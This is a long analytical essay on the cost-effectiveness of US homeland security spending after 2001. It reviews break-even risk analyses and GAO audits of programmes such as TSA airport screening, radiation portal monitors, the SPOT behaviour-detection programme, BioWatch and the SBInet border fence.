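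The flood models are an example of good practice. As the National Research Council described it, an analyst first estimates from river records how often the river will reach a given flow. Engineers then work out how high the water will rise and whether the levee will hold, and the third step is to value the flooded property. Each step has documented assumptions, and analysts can compare predictions with later floods. Uncertainty by a factor of three to ten is still common even in mature risk assessments, but the analysts know roughly how large it is.

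DHS had not documented most of its terrorism models properly or submitted them to outside experts, and some gave precise-looking answers that the evidence could not support. The grant programmes mostly used population as a proxy for risk. The arithmetic was also sometimes wrong. Mueller and Stewart cite a Congressional Research Service analysis which found that DHS often scored a target out of 80 for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and out of 20 for the likelihood of attack, then added the two scores. A target that nobody would attack could therefore score 80 out of 100.

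Mueller and Stewart quote the review, which supports them on the state of DHS's analysis but also contains a serious objection to their own method. The committee concluded that the usual formula for risk, which multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, does not work for terrorism because the three affect one another. Terrorists, unlike floods, may choose a target because it is poorly defended. The committee recommended models in which attackers respond to defences, such as game-theoretic models. Mueller and Stewart's formula, which treats likelihood as fixed, is the kind of multiplication the committee warned against.

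This probably matters little for the $75 billion as a whole, because a break-even analysis doesn't forecast the likelihood of an attack. If attackers switch to unguarded targets, the spending reduces risk by less than Mueller and Stewart assumed, which strengthens their case.

The objection is stronger for single measures, because a door or a scanner may only send the attacker elsewhere. James Loy, a former deputy secretary of homeland security, argued that terrorists turned to shoe bombs once airlines had hardened their cockpit doors. Mueller and Stewart replied that few of the doors were in place when the shoe bomber boarded his flight in December 2001. They are right about the dates, but that answers only Loy's example, and attackers may still shift targets or methods in response to other measures. For the same reason, the low number of attacks while security was high doesn't reliably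 show what would happen if security were cut.

### Secret plots and deterred terrorists

An obvious objection to the break-even figures is that the public never hears about most of the attacks that security prevents. Mueller and Stewart counted 54 known cases of Islamist terrorists who planned or committed violence in the United States in the twelve years after September 11. They killed 19 people. Few of the failed plots could have done $500 million in damage, and some involved little more than a grenade in a shopping-centre bin.

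Mueller and Stewart doubted that the government had kept much bigger plots secret, since police and intelligence agencies usually publicised their successes. When Dana Priest of the Washington Post asked officials who spoke of secret victories to describe some, even in general terms, none did. Prosecutors used lesser charges, such as immigration offences, against many suspects, but none of those released after short sentences turned up later in the 54 cases.

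Deterrence is harder to rule out because a deterred terrorist leaves no evidence. Mueller and Stewart accepted that guards may have kept attackers away from military bases, but pointed out that the attackers could choose recruiting offices in town instead. There were also few plots in the months after September 11, before most of the new security existed. Mueller and Stewart asked why the clever terrorists, if they were still at large, had done nothing for more than a decade.

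These replies are sensible guesses about motives, but Mueller and Stewart's own assumptions allow a better test. If 300 Boston-sized attacks a year would otherwise have occurred and all security measures together stopped 95 percent of them, 15 a year would have succeeded. The country suffered about one such attack in twelve years. To have prevented 150 a year while letting so few through, security would have had to stop more than 99.9 percent of attacks, whether by catching plotters or deterring them. Secret and deterred plots therefore cannot justify the spending if they were of ordinary size.

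The same test provides almost no evidence about the largest attacks. If terrorists attempted three attacks like September 11 every four years and 5 percent succeeded, there would be one success about every 27 years, so twelve years without one is consistent with that rate of attempts.

### Public fear and the cost of overreaction

Terrorism frightens people more than most dangers, and a government might reasonably spend extra to prevent it. A study commissioned by DHS suggested counting a life lost to terrorism at twice the usual $6 million or $7 million. Mueller and Stewart used the ordinary value and added indirect losses case by case. Doubling the value of a life would cut the Fort Hood threshold from 1,500 attacks a year to about 800. It would lower the September 11 threshold only from three attacks every four years to roughly two every three, because lives made up just a tenth of that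 loss.

Mueller and Stewart also argued that the fear caused by attacks varies widely. The Fort Hood shooting, for example, killed 13 people but caused little lasting alarm or economic damage. They cited OMB's guidance that officials should be neutral towards risk, meaning they should treat a certain loss of ten lives and a 1 percent chance of losing a thousand as equally bad. Spending heavily on a frightening danger leaves less money for less frightening ones that kill more people.

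The greater worry is that an attack may frighten a government into overreacting. After September 11 the United States went to war in Afghanistan and Iraq, at a cost far above the direct damage from the attacks. Mueller and Stewart calculated that if an attack set off another war as expensive as the one in Iraq, the extra security spending would break even by preventing about one such attack every thirty years. They argued that the sensible remedy is to restrain the overreaction. They later added that the extra security had not been a substitute for war after 2001, since the country paid for both.

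That advice is good for a president but less useful to a security agency, which cannot decide whether the country goes to war and has to plan for how the government is likely to respond. If a very large attack would probably lead to a very expensive response, preventing it is worth more than $200 billion. This objection holds, but only for attacks large enough to lead to war, unlike those in Boston and at Fort Hood.

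### Rare catastrophes

The results of these models therefore depend on the largest attacks. Mueller and Stewart noted that some people regard September 11 as an aberration, since it killed several times as many people as any other terrorist attack in history. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, tested whether it was a statistical outlier. They took 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007, removed September 11, fitted several curves to the largest remaining events, and used the curves to estimate the probability of at least one attack of that size. They repeated this on many random resamplings of the data, because a few big events can easily distort a curve. The estimates fell between 11 and 35 percent, so September 11 was not an outlier.

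One of their curves, a power law, shows why large attacks matter so much to the argument. Among attacks that kill at least ten people, each doubling of the death toll makes an attack at least that deadly only about 2.6 times rarer. If the curve holds for the largest attacks, fewer than one in a hundred of these attacks kill 300 people or more, but they account for about a quarter of the deaths. This undercuts one of Mueller and Stewart's favourite comparisons, that Islamist terrorists killed 200 to 300 people a year outside war zones, fewer than the 320 Americans who drowned in bathtubs. The number of bathtub drownings will be close to 320 again next year, whereas even a decade of terrorism records may not include the kind of large attack that matters most.

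Yet Clauset and Woodard's estimate does not justify the $75 billion increase. A chance of 11 to 35 percent over forty years means one such attack somewhere in the world every 90 to 340 years. Security at the time presumably prevented some attacks, but even if it stopped nine out of ten, the underlying rate would be one every 9 to 34 years worldwide. To justify the increase, the rate would have to be three every four years in the United States alone. The FBI's threshold of one every sixty years is much easier to believe. So is the threshold of one every thirty years for an attack that starts a war, although it depends on more pessimistic assumptions.

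Disagreement remains over nuclear terrorism. Mueller and Stewart assumed that the spending would remove 45 percent of the risk and found that its benefits would at least equal its cost if the chance of a nuclear bomb going off in the middle of a crowded city were 3.3 percent or more each year. Vice President Dick Cheney had said in 2001 that even a 1 percent chance of al-Qaeda having a nuclear weapon required the government to act as if it were certain. The chance of al-Qaeda setting one off in Manhattan would be smaller still, so Cheney's figure falls well short of the threshold. But there is no record of nuclear attacks by terrorists from which to estimate the true chance, so data could not refute an estimate of 4 percent.

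Mueller and Stewart looked to insurance premiums for a market estimate of terrorism risk. In 2009 the median terrorism premium on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year, which implies a chance of attack below one in 30,000. But the federal government was sharing insurers' terrorism risk, so premiums would tend to understate the biggest losses.

Their best answer to the nuclear argument is that people who fear a nuclear bomb should spend money on stopping one. Airport screeners, concrete barriers and fusion centers would do little to help. If the $75 billion removed only 10 percent of the nuclear risk, it would break even only if a Grand Central explosion would otherwise happen every seven years. A catastrophic threat can justify a programme aimed at preventing it, but it is a poor reason for a general increase in spending.

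Even Mueller and Stewart called the first rush of spending understandable. Intelligence agencies were estimating that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were in the country, and Rudy Giuliani, then New York's mayor, later recalled that security experts had expected dozens of attacks over many years. By 2005, the FBI and other agencies had reported that they could not find any true al-Qaeda sleeper cells in the United States, yet federal homeland security spending rose by more than a third over the next four years.

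The government could also have learned more about how well its measures worked. Mueller and Stewart assumed effectiveness of 50 percent for the whole increase and 90 percent for the FBI, choosing figures that favoured the spending. An agency can test a checkpoint by sending someone through with a fake bomb, although it cannot run an experiment to find out how often terrorists will attack.

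## Tests and controlled comparisons of security programmes

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of DHS that runs airport checkpoints, regularly sends undercover staff through them with fake bombs and weapons. DHS's inspector general does the same. According to GAO's 2006 report *Aviation Security*, these tests are designed to reveal vulnerabilities, and TSA was using the results to revise some procedures. The results are normally secret, but in 2015 ABC News reported that the inspector general's testers got fake weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Jeh Johnson, then secretary of homeland security, replied that such numbers never look good out of context, but he also moved TSA's acting head to another job and ordered more training for screeners and new tests of their equipment. In 2017 ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80 percent in another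 round of tests.

The 2015 figure estimates how often screeners miss an object that a trained tester is trying to hide. Seventy attempts are enough to show that the rate was very high. If they had been a random sample, the true rate would probably lie between 88 and 99 percent. But testers know the procedures and look for weak points, so they should get past screeners more often than most terrorists would. The rate is also a poor guide to how often screeners miss items that passengers forgot they were carrying. Screeners found 2,653 guns in carry-on bags in 2015, but nobody knows how many they missed.

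A failure rate also doesn't measure how much a checkpoint reduces terrorism. It helps estimate only part of one variable in Mueller and Stewart's formula, the share of risk that a measure removes. A checkpoint that catches 4 percent of skilled smugglers may still deter people who believe it would catch them, at least until they learn its failure rate from the news.

Unlike the inspector general, DHS offices that tested equipment they wanted to buy had a stake in a good result.

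### The puffers

The explosives trace portal, or "puffer", was a booth that blew bursts of air at a passenger to dislodge particles from skin and clothing, then analysed the particles for explosives. TSA bought 207 puffers and installed 101 of them at 36 airports, starting in July 2005. It stopped installing them in June 2006 because the machines kept breaking down and cost too much to install and maintain.

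GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009) describes how this happened. TSA tested earlier models in laboratories and at a few airports in 2004 and 2005, and the results suggested that the machines were unreliable. It then bought later models without testing them in a working airport. TSA had written 157 requirements for the puffer but checked only some of them before buying, and officials could not tell GAO which ones or why they had left out the rest. The manufacturers had also configured the field-test machines differently from those that had passed in the laboratory. They took more than six months to recreate the laboratory versions, and in the meantime TSA decided to give General Electric a contract without competition.

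A puffer was supposed to run for 1,460 hours, or about two months of continuous use, between critical failures. From January to May 2006, General Electric's machines averaged 559 hours, partly because dirt and humidity in airports damaged them. Earlier field tests had missed the problem, and one official said the tests had not collected enough data. Judged by availability alone, the same machines would have seemed to barely miss their target, since they were available 98.05 percent of the time against a requirement of 98.38 percent.

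TSA told GAO that it had deployed the puffer machines quickly because suicide bombers had attacked Russian airliners in 2004. That worry was reasonable, and waiting for tests would have left a gap in security if the puffers worked. But TSA couldn't say whether they were any better than the existing checks. In 2009 it was still using 90 of them and had 116 in storage.

GAO recommended that TSA test equipment in airports before deploying it, and DHS agreed. TSA later said that it had tested its next large purchase, the full-body scanner, in this way, finishing in late 2009 before deployment fully began. GAO reported in 2010 that TSA had raised the planned number of scanners from 878 to 1,800 after a man tried to blow up an airliner on December 25, 2009. GAO told Congress that it was unclear whether the scanners would have detected the device he used.

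### Radiation monitors and the Nevada tests

Trucks entering the United States drive slowly between large radiation detectors. The older detectors detect radiation but cannot identify its source, so cat litter, granite and ceramic tiles can set them off. At Los Angeles and Long Beach, such alarms occurred up to 600 times a day. After each alarm, officers had to check the truck again with a second monitor and a handheld device that identifies the source.

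In 2005 DHS's nuclear detection office began work on the advanced spectroscopic portal, a monitor meant to detect and identify radiation in one pass. The office planned to spend $2 billion to $3 billion. In July 2006 it awarded development contracts to three companies, mainly on the basis of performance tests in 2005. But it justified buying and deploying the monitors with a cost-benefit analysis based on their expected performance instead of test data. Congress then barred full-scale purchases until the secretary certified a significant improvement, which made the next tests, at a government site in Nevada in early 2007, very important.

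Aloise and Rhodes (2007), two GAO officials, described in their congressional testimony *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* how those tests favoured the new monitors. Before the formal tests, the office let the manufacturers practise on almost all the materials it would use and adjust their software to recognise them. It also tested whether harmless radioactive cargo could mask nuclear material, but the cargo it chose gave off too little radiation to hide much. Scientists from the Energy Department's laboratories had warned about this in November 2006, and the office replied that it could not get stronger radioactive materials before the certification deadline.

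The office's tests put the old system at a disadvantage. Border officers are supposed to send the data to specialists when a handheld device gives an unclear reading, but the tests left that step out.

The office defended its choice of cargo by pointing out that the cargo's radiation matched the average for goods at a New York terminal, but a smuggler would have good reason to pick cargo that emits much more. The office also tested 12 combinations of materials and called these tests blind, although it used some of the same nuclear materials to calibrate the monitors every day.

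DHS then appointed an independent review team. According to American City & County's *Report Finds Inconclusive Answers To Radiation Detector Test*, the team discounted GAO's finding of bias and found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the data, but concluded that the tests could not show whether the monitors would detect objects someone might really smuggle. Both GAO and the team thought the results too weak to support a decision to buy.

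The office ran much better tests in 2008. It kept the manufacturers away, held no practice runs with the test objects, and had border officers operate the handheld devices. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2009) called the results credible but mixed. The new monitors were better than the old ones at detecting certain nuclear materials behind light shielding. Both kinds usually found the material when there was slightly less shielding and had difficulty when there was slightly more.

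The new monitors had a clear advantage only within a narrow range of shielding, which included the level in the government's official guidance. The Energy Department had based that level on what the old monitors could detect, without analysing how well smugglers could shield their material. A new monitor could therefore pass the test by being slightly better than the old one and still miss material that a competent smuggler had shielded.

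DHS replied that GAO should have compared whole systems, including the handheld devices. The National Research Council's *Evaluating Testing, Costs, and Benefits of Advanced Spectroscopic Portals* (2011) found other problems with this comparison. It criticised the office for averaging all its test runs for each nuclear material into one score, and used invented data to show how this can go wrong.

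| Iron shielding | Test runs | New monitor identifies the material | Handheld device identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 cm | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 cm | 6 | 100% | 67% |
| 12 cm | 6 | 100% | 33% |
| 16 cm | 9 | 67% | 0% |
| 20 cm | 9 | 33% | 0% |
| 24 cm | 9 | 0% | 0% |

The new monitor's average score is 65 percent across all 51 runs, but 71 percent across the results for the seven thicknesses of iron. An office that wanted to make the monitor look better could increase its average lead over the handheld device, without changing the equipment, by adding runs at 12 or 16 centimetres, where that lead is largest. The committee preferred to describe the difference in terms of iron thickness. In this example, the new monitor performs as well as the handheld device does with 8 centimetres less iron in the way.

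The committee also pointed to a cheaper option. Sandia National Laboratories ran the handheld readings from the 2008 tests through software that DHS already owned, and the results improved dramatically. In some cases they were better than the new monitors' results, although most of those differences were within the margin of error. In other cases the handheld devices were still worse. Each handheld device cost about $27,000 over ten years, against roughly $1.2 million for a new monitor. The office argued that officers could not always find the right place on a container to hold the device. The committee accepted this but thought such a cheap option still belonged in the cost-benefit analysis.

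GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013) reports that the new radiation monitors did worst in real traffic. DHS required them to send at least 80 percent fewer trucks for a second inspection than the old monitors did. When border officers first tried them in early 2009, the new monitors sent more. After engineers raised the alarm thresholds, they sent about 70 percent fewer, but most of the remaining alarms falsely indicated material for a nuclear weapon. One monitor also shut down without alerting anyone. Trucks would have entered the country unscreened if the old equipment had not been running alongside it.

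In late 2010 DHS tried the radiation monitors for second inspections only, and they failed six of ten criteria. They sometimes did not turn on in the morning, and direct sunlight interfered with them. In July 2011 DHS announced that it would not deploy them on a large scale, after spending about $230 million, according to Government Executive's *Homeland Security cancels troubled radiation detector effort* (2011). The Center for Public Integrity's *Officials turn to cheaper detectors to find a terrorist's nuclear materials* reports that a GAO director told Congress the cancellation was the best evidence that the department was learning from its mistakes.

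Even the decision to cancel rested partly on weak analysis. DHS officials said the monitors required trucks to average 2 miles an hour during second inspections and that border officers could not enforce that speed. They had no data to support this when GAO asked, and the nuclear detection office's acting director later testified that state weigh stations could hold trucks to that speed.

### Behaviour detection at airports

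In TSA's behaviour-detection programme, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), officers watched passengers and used their judgment to assign points for signs of stress, fear or deception. Passengers with enough points got extra screening, and officers referred those who collected more points during that screening to the police. A pilot in 2003 and 2004 tested only whether airports could run the programme. By fiscal 2012, TSA had about 3,000 behaviour-detection officers at 176 airports and had spent about $900 million on the programme, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013).

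DHS published a validation study of SPOT in April 2011, four years after the programme's national rollout. Over eleven months at 43 airports, officers screened about 23,000 passengers chosen under the SPOT rules and 72,000 chosen at random. Passengers counted as high-risk if, for example, they carried false documents or serious prohibited items, or if police arrested them. DHS concluded that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify such a passenger, depending on the outcome measured.

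Using a random comparison group was the right idea, and better than anything TSA had done with the puffers, but the airports carried it out poorly. At one, officers called out whatever number came to mind, such as seven, and picked the seventh passenger. Local officials excluded types of passengers they thought it unreasonable to search. DHS collected 61 percent of the random sample between July and September but only 33 percent of the SPOT sample, so seasonal differences among travellers could have affected the comparison. The officers also knew how each passenger had been selected and may have searched the randomly selected passengers less carefully.

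The arrest figures had a more basic flaw. Passengers chosen for their behaviour began the extra screening with enough points to have triggered it, while those chosen at random began with few or none. Officers called the police when a passenger in either group reached the same total. Since police could arrest only the passengers they met, SPOT would have produced more arrests than random selection even if the behaviours did not help predict them. Most SPOT arrests were for reasons such as outstanding warrants, public drunkenness and disorderly conduct. In 2008 JASON, a group of scientists advising the Defense Department, had warned against treating success in catching drug smugglers or people with warrants as success in catching terrorists.

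GAO reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies, which found that people correctly identify deception from behaviour about 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. These studies may understate what officers can do at an airport, where a terrorist has far more to fear than a volunteer in an experiment. In a study of a similar programme at an airport abroad, officers seemed to choose passengers who needed further questioning more often than random selection did. But the difference disappeared when the researchers compared those passengers with others of similar physical appearance, and they concluded that it had come largely from profiling.

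SPOT officers applied the method inconsistently. Over two years, their referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 passengers per 160 hours worked, and at least 76 of 2,199 officers were not associated with any referrals. Some of this variation may reflect differences between airports, as TSA argued.

DHS maintained that the validation study's limitations were minimal and its results reliable. It rejected GAO's recommendation to limit funding until it had better evidence, partly because it disagreed with GAO's analysis of the behavioural signs. TSA had used the study in an analysis of the programme's return on investment. Another TSA analysis, which also assumed that the officers were effective, proposed adding 584 more at a cost of about $42 million a year. GAO concluded that the data were not enough to determine whether SPOT worked, and it asked Congress to consider this when funding the programme.

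TSA later shortened its list of signs to 36, and in 2017 GAO found that the agency had no valid evidence for 28 of them. By then TSA was moving the specialist officers back into ordinary screening jobs.

### BioWatch

BioWatch, which DHS set up in 2003 after the anthrax letters, is a network of air samplers in more than 30 cities. Pumps draw air through filters, which staff usually collect once a day and laboratories test for the DNA of a few dangerous germs. The process takes 12 to 36 hours, but early warning could still save many lives, because doctors can treat people exposed to anthrax before they fall ill.

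The government installed the BioWatch air samplers within months, without first writing technical requirements for what they had to detect. In 2015 GAO reported that DHS still lacked reliable information about the system's ability to detect an attack. The department had run tests and computer simulations, but the tests did not fully reproduce conditions in a city. A National Academies committee had already called for better technical and operational testing.

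DHS officials said they had deployed the system quickly to meet an urgent need, and that it could detect a catastrophic attack, which they defined as one large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. The detection claim may be true, but without a technical requirement nobody could say what test result would disprove it.

The laboratories had reported 149 detections by 2014, and none came from an attack. Relatives of the germs the system tests for, and sometimes those germs themselves, live naturally in soil and animals. The detections are useful evidence about unwanted alarms, but DHS cannot use them to estimate how often the system would miss a real release.

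DHS also planned an automated version that would analyse samples inside the device and report within hours. In 2011 it estimated the lifetime cost at $5.8 billion. It cancelled the purchase in 2014, after a study of alternatives did not show enough benefit to justify the cost.

### What researchers could measure

Equipment tests can show whether a device detects bombs, but governments also need to know whether using it reduces attacks. Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley searched for such evidence when preparing *Are Counter-Terrorism Strategies Effective?* (2006), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration. Of the more than 20,000 publications on terrorism they found, only seven contained evaluations of counterterrorism measures that were at least moderately rigorous. This meant roughly that the evaluations compared attacks before and after a measure while accounting for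 other trends.

Metal detectors were the clearest success among the measures. Hijackings fell after airports introduced them in the 1970s, but some other kinds of attack appeared to increase. This supports the National Research Council's concern that attackers adapt to defences, so counting only hijackings would exaggerate the benefit. Military retaliation did worse. Terrorist attacks rose for a time after the United States bombed Libya in 1986. The seven studies are too few to judge counterterrorism in general, and they covered almost none of the programmes that the United States expanded after 2001.

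Economists also found good evidence that extra policing during terror alerts had the side benefit of reducing crime. *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime* (2005), by Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok, compared crime in Washington on days of high and ordinary terror alert. Police put more officers on the streets during high alerts for reasons unrelated to local crime, so the comparison avoids a common problem in research on policing, which is that cities with more crime tend to hire more police.

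Over 506 days in 2002 and 2003, Washington had about seven fewer crimes a day during high terror alerts, a fall of nearly 7 percent. In the police district around the National Mall, where extra protection was likely to be concentrated, crime fell by about 15 percent. Klick and Tabarrok checked whether tourists had stayed away, but subway ridership hardly changed. They had no daily figures for police on duty, so they had to assume how many extra officers there were.

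Mirko Draca, Stephen Machin and Robert Witt had better data for *Panic on the Streets of London* (2011). After the bombings of July 2005, London's police moved officers into five central boroughs for six weeks, raising police hours there by more than 30 percent. Crime in those boroughs fell by about 11 percent relative to the rest of the city and rose again when the extra officers left. This timing suggests that the policing reduced crime, because residents and visitors frightened away by the bombings would probably not all have returned in that same week. Draca, Machin and Witt estimated that 10 percent more policing cuts crime by 3 or 4 percent, close to the estimate from Washington.

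These comparisons are the most convincing, and the benefit they show is real. A city deciding whether to pay for extra patrols during an alert should count it. But the benefit depends on police officers being able to deal with thieves as well as terrorists, so the results can't be extended to radiation monitors.

### Why the effect on terrorism went unmeasured

Klick and Tabarrok could use changes in the alert level to study crime because Washington had about a hundred crimes a day. The same design would have been useless for studying terrorism, since almost no days had attacks, whether the alert was high or low.

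Suppose TSA installed a device at half the country's airports, chosen at random, to test whether it reduced attacks. By a rough calculation using the usual statistical standards, the trial would need to run until about 65 attacks had occurred to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 50 percent fall. That would take almost 800 years at the rate of Boston-sized attacks in the United States after September 11, which was roughly one every twelve years. Even then, attackers could spoil the comparison by moving from protected airports to unprotected ones.

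Deterrence adds a further difficulty, because there was no widely accepted method for measuring it, as the National Research Council noted.

Agencies were right that they could not easily measure their effect on terrorism, but that does not excuse their failure to measure what they could. GAO found in 2009 that TSA had no measures of how far its checkpoint technologies reduced risk. TSA could have completed an experiment in weeks by installing puffers (machines that detect traces of explosives) in some checkpoint lanes but not others, then sending undercover testers carrying such traces through both.

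## Audits of large contracts signed in a hurry

TSA could stop buying the puffers when they kept breaking down. An agency has less freedom when it has hired a company for a large job that it is still defining. Auditors examined two such contracts in detail. The 2002 contract to recruit airport screeners produced what Congress had asked for, but at seven times the original price. The contract for SBInet, the "virtual fence" along the Mexican border, produced a small part of what DHS had planned.

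### Recruiting the airport screeners

Congress created TSA in November 2001 and gave it a year to replace the private guards at passenger checkpoints with federal screeners. The deadline for baggage screeners was the end of 2002. The new agency had 12 employees. The fullest account of what followed is the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Transportation Security Administration’s Management Controls* (2005).

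In January 2002 TSA invited bids to hire screeners without saying how many it needed. When companies asked, it suggested that they assume 28,000 to 50,000 or more. The bids varied enormously, as TSA had expected. In February TSA chose NCS Pearson, which had a national network of testing centres and offered to hire 30,000 screeners over 32 weeks for $104 million.

Within a month TSA changed the plan. It wanted applicants to take all their tests, including the medical ones, in a single day and within two hours' drive of their local airport, so Pearson had to set up about 150 temporary centres, many in hotels. TSA did not analyse what this would cost, and the inspector general could not establish who had made the decision. DHS officials said Pearson's own centres had failed to attract enough applicants for Baltimore's airport. The Vindicator's *Contract to hire screeners adds $343 million, but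 why?* disputed this, citing documents and interviews indicating that government officials had considered the change before signing the contract and imposed it well before the Baltimore hiring.

TSA did not give Pearson a schedule of airports until June 14, and it kept revising the staffing figures afterwards. Pearson sometimes had only a few days to find a site.

| | Pearson's proposal, February 2002 | Outcome |
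|---|---|---|
| Applicants assessed | 35,000 | 328,000 |
| Candidates qualified | 30,000 | 129,000 |
| Screeners hired | 30,000 | 56,267 |
| Time for the main work | 32 weeks | about 13 weeks |
| Cost | $104 million | $741 million |
| Cost per applicant assessed | about $3,000 | about $2,300 |
| Cost per screener hired | about $3,500 | about $13,200 |

The number of assessments grew ninefold for three reasons. TSA hired almost twice as many screeners as Pearson had proposed, it wanted qualified people in reserve to replace those who left, and applicants failed far more often than Pearson had expected. The cost per applicant fell, so the extra volume could account for the whole increase in cost. But a company with testing centres already running should become much cheaper per applicant when it assesses nine times as many people. The Vindicator put the cost of moving to hotels at $343 million,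 while the inspector general said no one could estimate with certainty what the original plan would have cost.

Newspapers singled out a resort and spa in Telluride, Colorado, where Pearson billed about $1.7 million and TSA hired 51 screeners. The resort was chosen after a travel firm had considered 13 hotels in four towns, most of which could not offer space for long enough or install fast data lines in time. Telluride accounted for about 0.2 percent of Pearson's bills. Small centres were generally expensive for each screener hired. Including a share of overheads, each of the four screeners hired through Topeka, Kansas, cost about $143,000, compared with $14,000 in New York.

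The larger failure was in controlling spending. TSA knew by April 2002 that the bill could reach $542 million, but its managers told Pearson to keep working without funding and to do whatever it took to meet the deadline, even outside the terms of the contract. The contracting officer did not formally approve the change until September. TSA then raised the contract ceiling in steps, from $154 million to $741 million. At one point it had not recorded $303 million of its obligations on the contract, which put it at risk of breaking the law against spending more than Congress has provided.

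The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which checks contractors' bills, confirmed that Pearson had spent what it billed but could not judge whether the costs were reasonable, and found inadequate documentation for $298 million. In December 2004 TSA settled at $741 million, $144 million less than Pearson had billed. The watchdog group POGO's *Must have read Matthew Lesko* describes a particularly bad subcontract, which Eclipse Events won without competition before the company legally existed. Eclipse could not document $15 million of its $24 million in expenses, and paid its president $5.4 million. In 2008 Pearson paid $5.6 million to resolve allegations of false claims, according to the Department of Justice's *Company to Pay $5.6 Million for Allegedly Overcharging U.S* (2008). Investigators alleged that it had billed the wrong rates for subcontractors' labour.

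TSA nevertheless had the screeners in place on time. By December 31, 2002, it had hired 56,267 screeners for about 433 airports. Mac Curtis, who ran Pearson's government business, complained in Washington Technology's *TSA screener work hits $700M* (2003) that people had forgotten this.

### SBInet from prototype to cancellation

DHS launched its border programme in November 2005, four years after the attacks, and hired Boeing in September 2006. Radars and ground sensors would detect people crossing the border, agents would use cameras to see who or what was there, and software would combine the data on one screen. DHS at first expected to cover the whole south-western border by early 2009. Jolie Lee of Federal News Network put the cost of the full programme at $6 billion to $8 billion.

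Boeing first built a prototype along 28 miles of the Arizona border for $20.7 million. The company finished eight months late, in February 2008, because it had trouble getting the cameras and radars to work with the software. DHS accepted the prototype even though it did not fully meet expectations.

DHS scaled back the next version, SBInet, while Boeing was building it. In September 2008 DHS planned to install it along 655 miles of border. By December it had cut the plan to 387 miles, and it eventually deployed the system along 53. In 2010 GAO published three audits of SBInet under the main title *Secure Border Initiative*. The May audit recorded how far the system's performance had fallen short of the original requirements and how far DHS had relaxed those requirements.

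| | Original requirement | Later standard or test result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of crossings detected | 95% | 70% (new standard) |
| Share of detected crossings correctly identified | 95% | 70% (new standard) |
| Share of time in working order | 95% | 85% (new standard) |
| Radar range | 20 km | 10 km at most (test) |
| Range at which daytime cameras could identify people | 10 km | 5 km (test) |
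| Range of the laser range finder | 10 km | under 2 km (test) |

A system that detects 70 percent of what crosses the border and identifies 70 percent of what it detects will identify only 49 percent of the total, compared with the 90 percent implied by the original standards. Some of the other cuts were sensible. DHS reduced the number of detailed requirements from 1,286 to 880, partly because it decided to use its existing communications network instead of having Boeing build one, and GAO gave it credit for that. But the programme's director said the performance standards were lowered because, when officials set the original ones, they had a limited understanding of what the Border Patrol needed.

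The January audit, GAO's *Secure Border Initiative* (2010), found that testers had departed from the approved procedures in 72 percent of cases. Some changes were trivial, such as adding an instruction to click "OK", but testers also rewrote entire procedures by hand during the tests. In one case they reduced the area and time that the radar scanned, ignored everything else, and recorded a pass. The programme office complained to Boeing in April 2009 that some changes seemed designed to pass the test. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the part of DHS responsible for the programme, later conceded that the changes were excessive but said that those in the system-level tests had not affected what the tests verified.

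Even so, the tests uncovered 1,333 defects in 17 months. According to Calvin Biesecker of Defense Daily, Randolph Hite of GAO said that testing was supposed to find defects, but that the programme was finding them faster than it could fix them. The number of unresolved defects rose from 24 in March 2008 to 330 a year later, then fell unevenly to 240 by July 2009. Nobody had assigned a priority to 60 percent of the defects, so managers could not easily tell whether the unresolved ones were minor.

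Border Patrol agents tried the system for a week in spring 2009. They thought the software was much better than what they had, but the cameras had only half the range of those already mounted on trucks.

The schedule was also unreliable. Boeing's master schedule omitted 57 percent of the activities in the programme's breakdown of the work. In December 2008 DHS expected to accept the first site, at Tucson, in September 2009. By February 2010 the proposed date had slipped by a year, to September 2010.

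Janet Napolitano, then secretary of homeland security, ordered a review of SBInet in January 2010 and in March froze spending beyond the first two sites. Congress took back $100 million of the frozen money that August, and Napolitano ended the programme in January 2011. IEEE Spectrum's *Napolitano Cancels the US $1 Billion SBInet Virtual Fence Project* quotes the review's conclusion that SBInet did not meet current standards for "viability and cost-effectiveness" and that it could not be a single solution for the whole border.

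By then DHS had spent nearly $1 billion, or about $19 million for each mile covered. That figure covers much more than the towers. GAO's October audit listed $850 million in orders to Boeing. The order to install the system at the two Arizona sites cost $148.5 million, or less than $3 million a mile, while three orders mainly for programme management and systems engineering cost $391 million. DHS had paid to design and manage a system for the whole border but installed it on only a small part.

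### How haste raised the costs

TSA's problems began with its failure to say how many screeners it needed. A company loses money on a fixed-price contract if the work takes longer than expected, so no company could sensibly quote a fixed price for hiring an unknown number of people. TSA therefore agreed to pay Pearson by the hour, up to a ceiling. A buyer has to supervise such a contract closely, because the company can bill more when the work takes longer. When TSA signed, it had one contracting officer, who was also handling many other large contracts. Its purchasing office had 13 employees by June 2002 and 73 contracting staff by January 2005, two years after the hiring rush.

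Lack of training was less of a problem for SBInet, where GAO found that the key officials had the required certificates. But the programme had far fewer government employees than planned, and they had too little time to review Boeing's work. In May 2010 the programme office had 105 government employees, 78 contractor staff and 11 people on loan. It left Boeing to maintain the master schedule, write the test plans and run most of the early tests. Boeing's scheduling tools could not include work outside its own contract, so the schedule left out many of the government's tasks. Using one contractor to check another did help with testing, where an independent company hired by DHS caught several of the worst problems.

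DHS also paid Boeing mostly for effort, by reimbursing its costs and adding a fee. Only about $44 million of the $850 million was in fixed-price orders, and two of those three orders still reimbursed Boeing's travel costs. DHS tracked progress by comparing the value of the work Boeing had done with the value of the work planned by that date. Some work, such as general management, has no finished product to measure, so this method counts it as done once the planned time has passed. GAO advises scrutiny when such work exceeds 15 percent of a budget. In six SBInet work plans it made up 34 to 85 percent, so a large part of the programme could never appear to be behind schedule.

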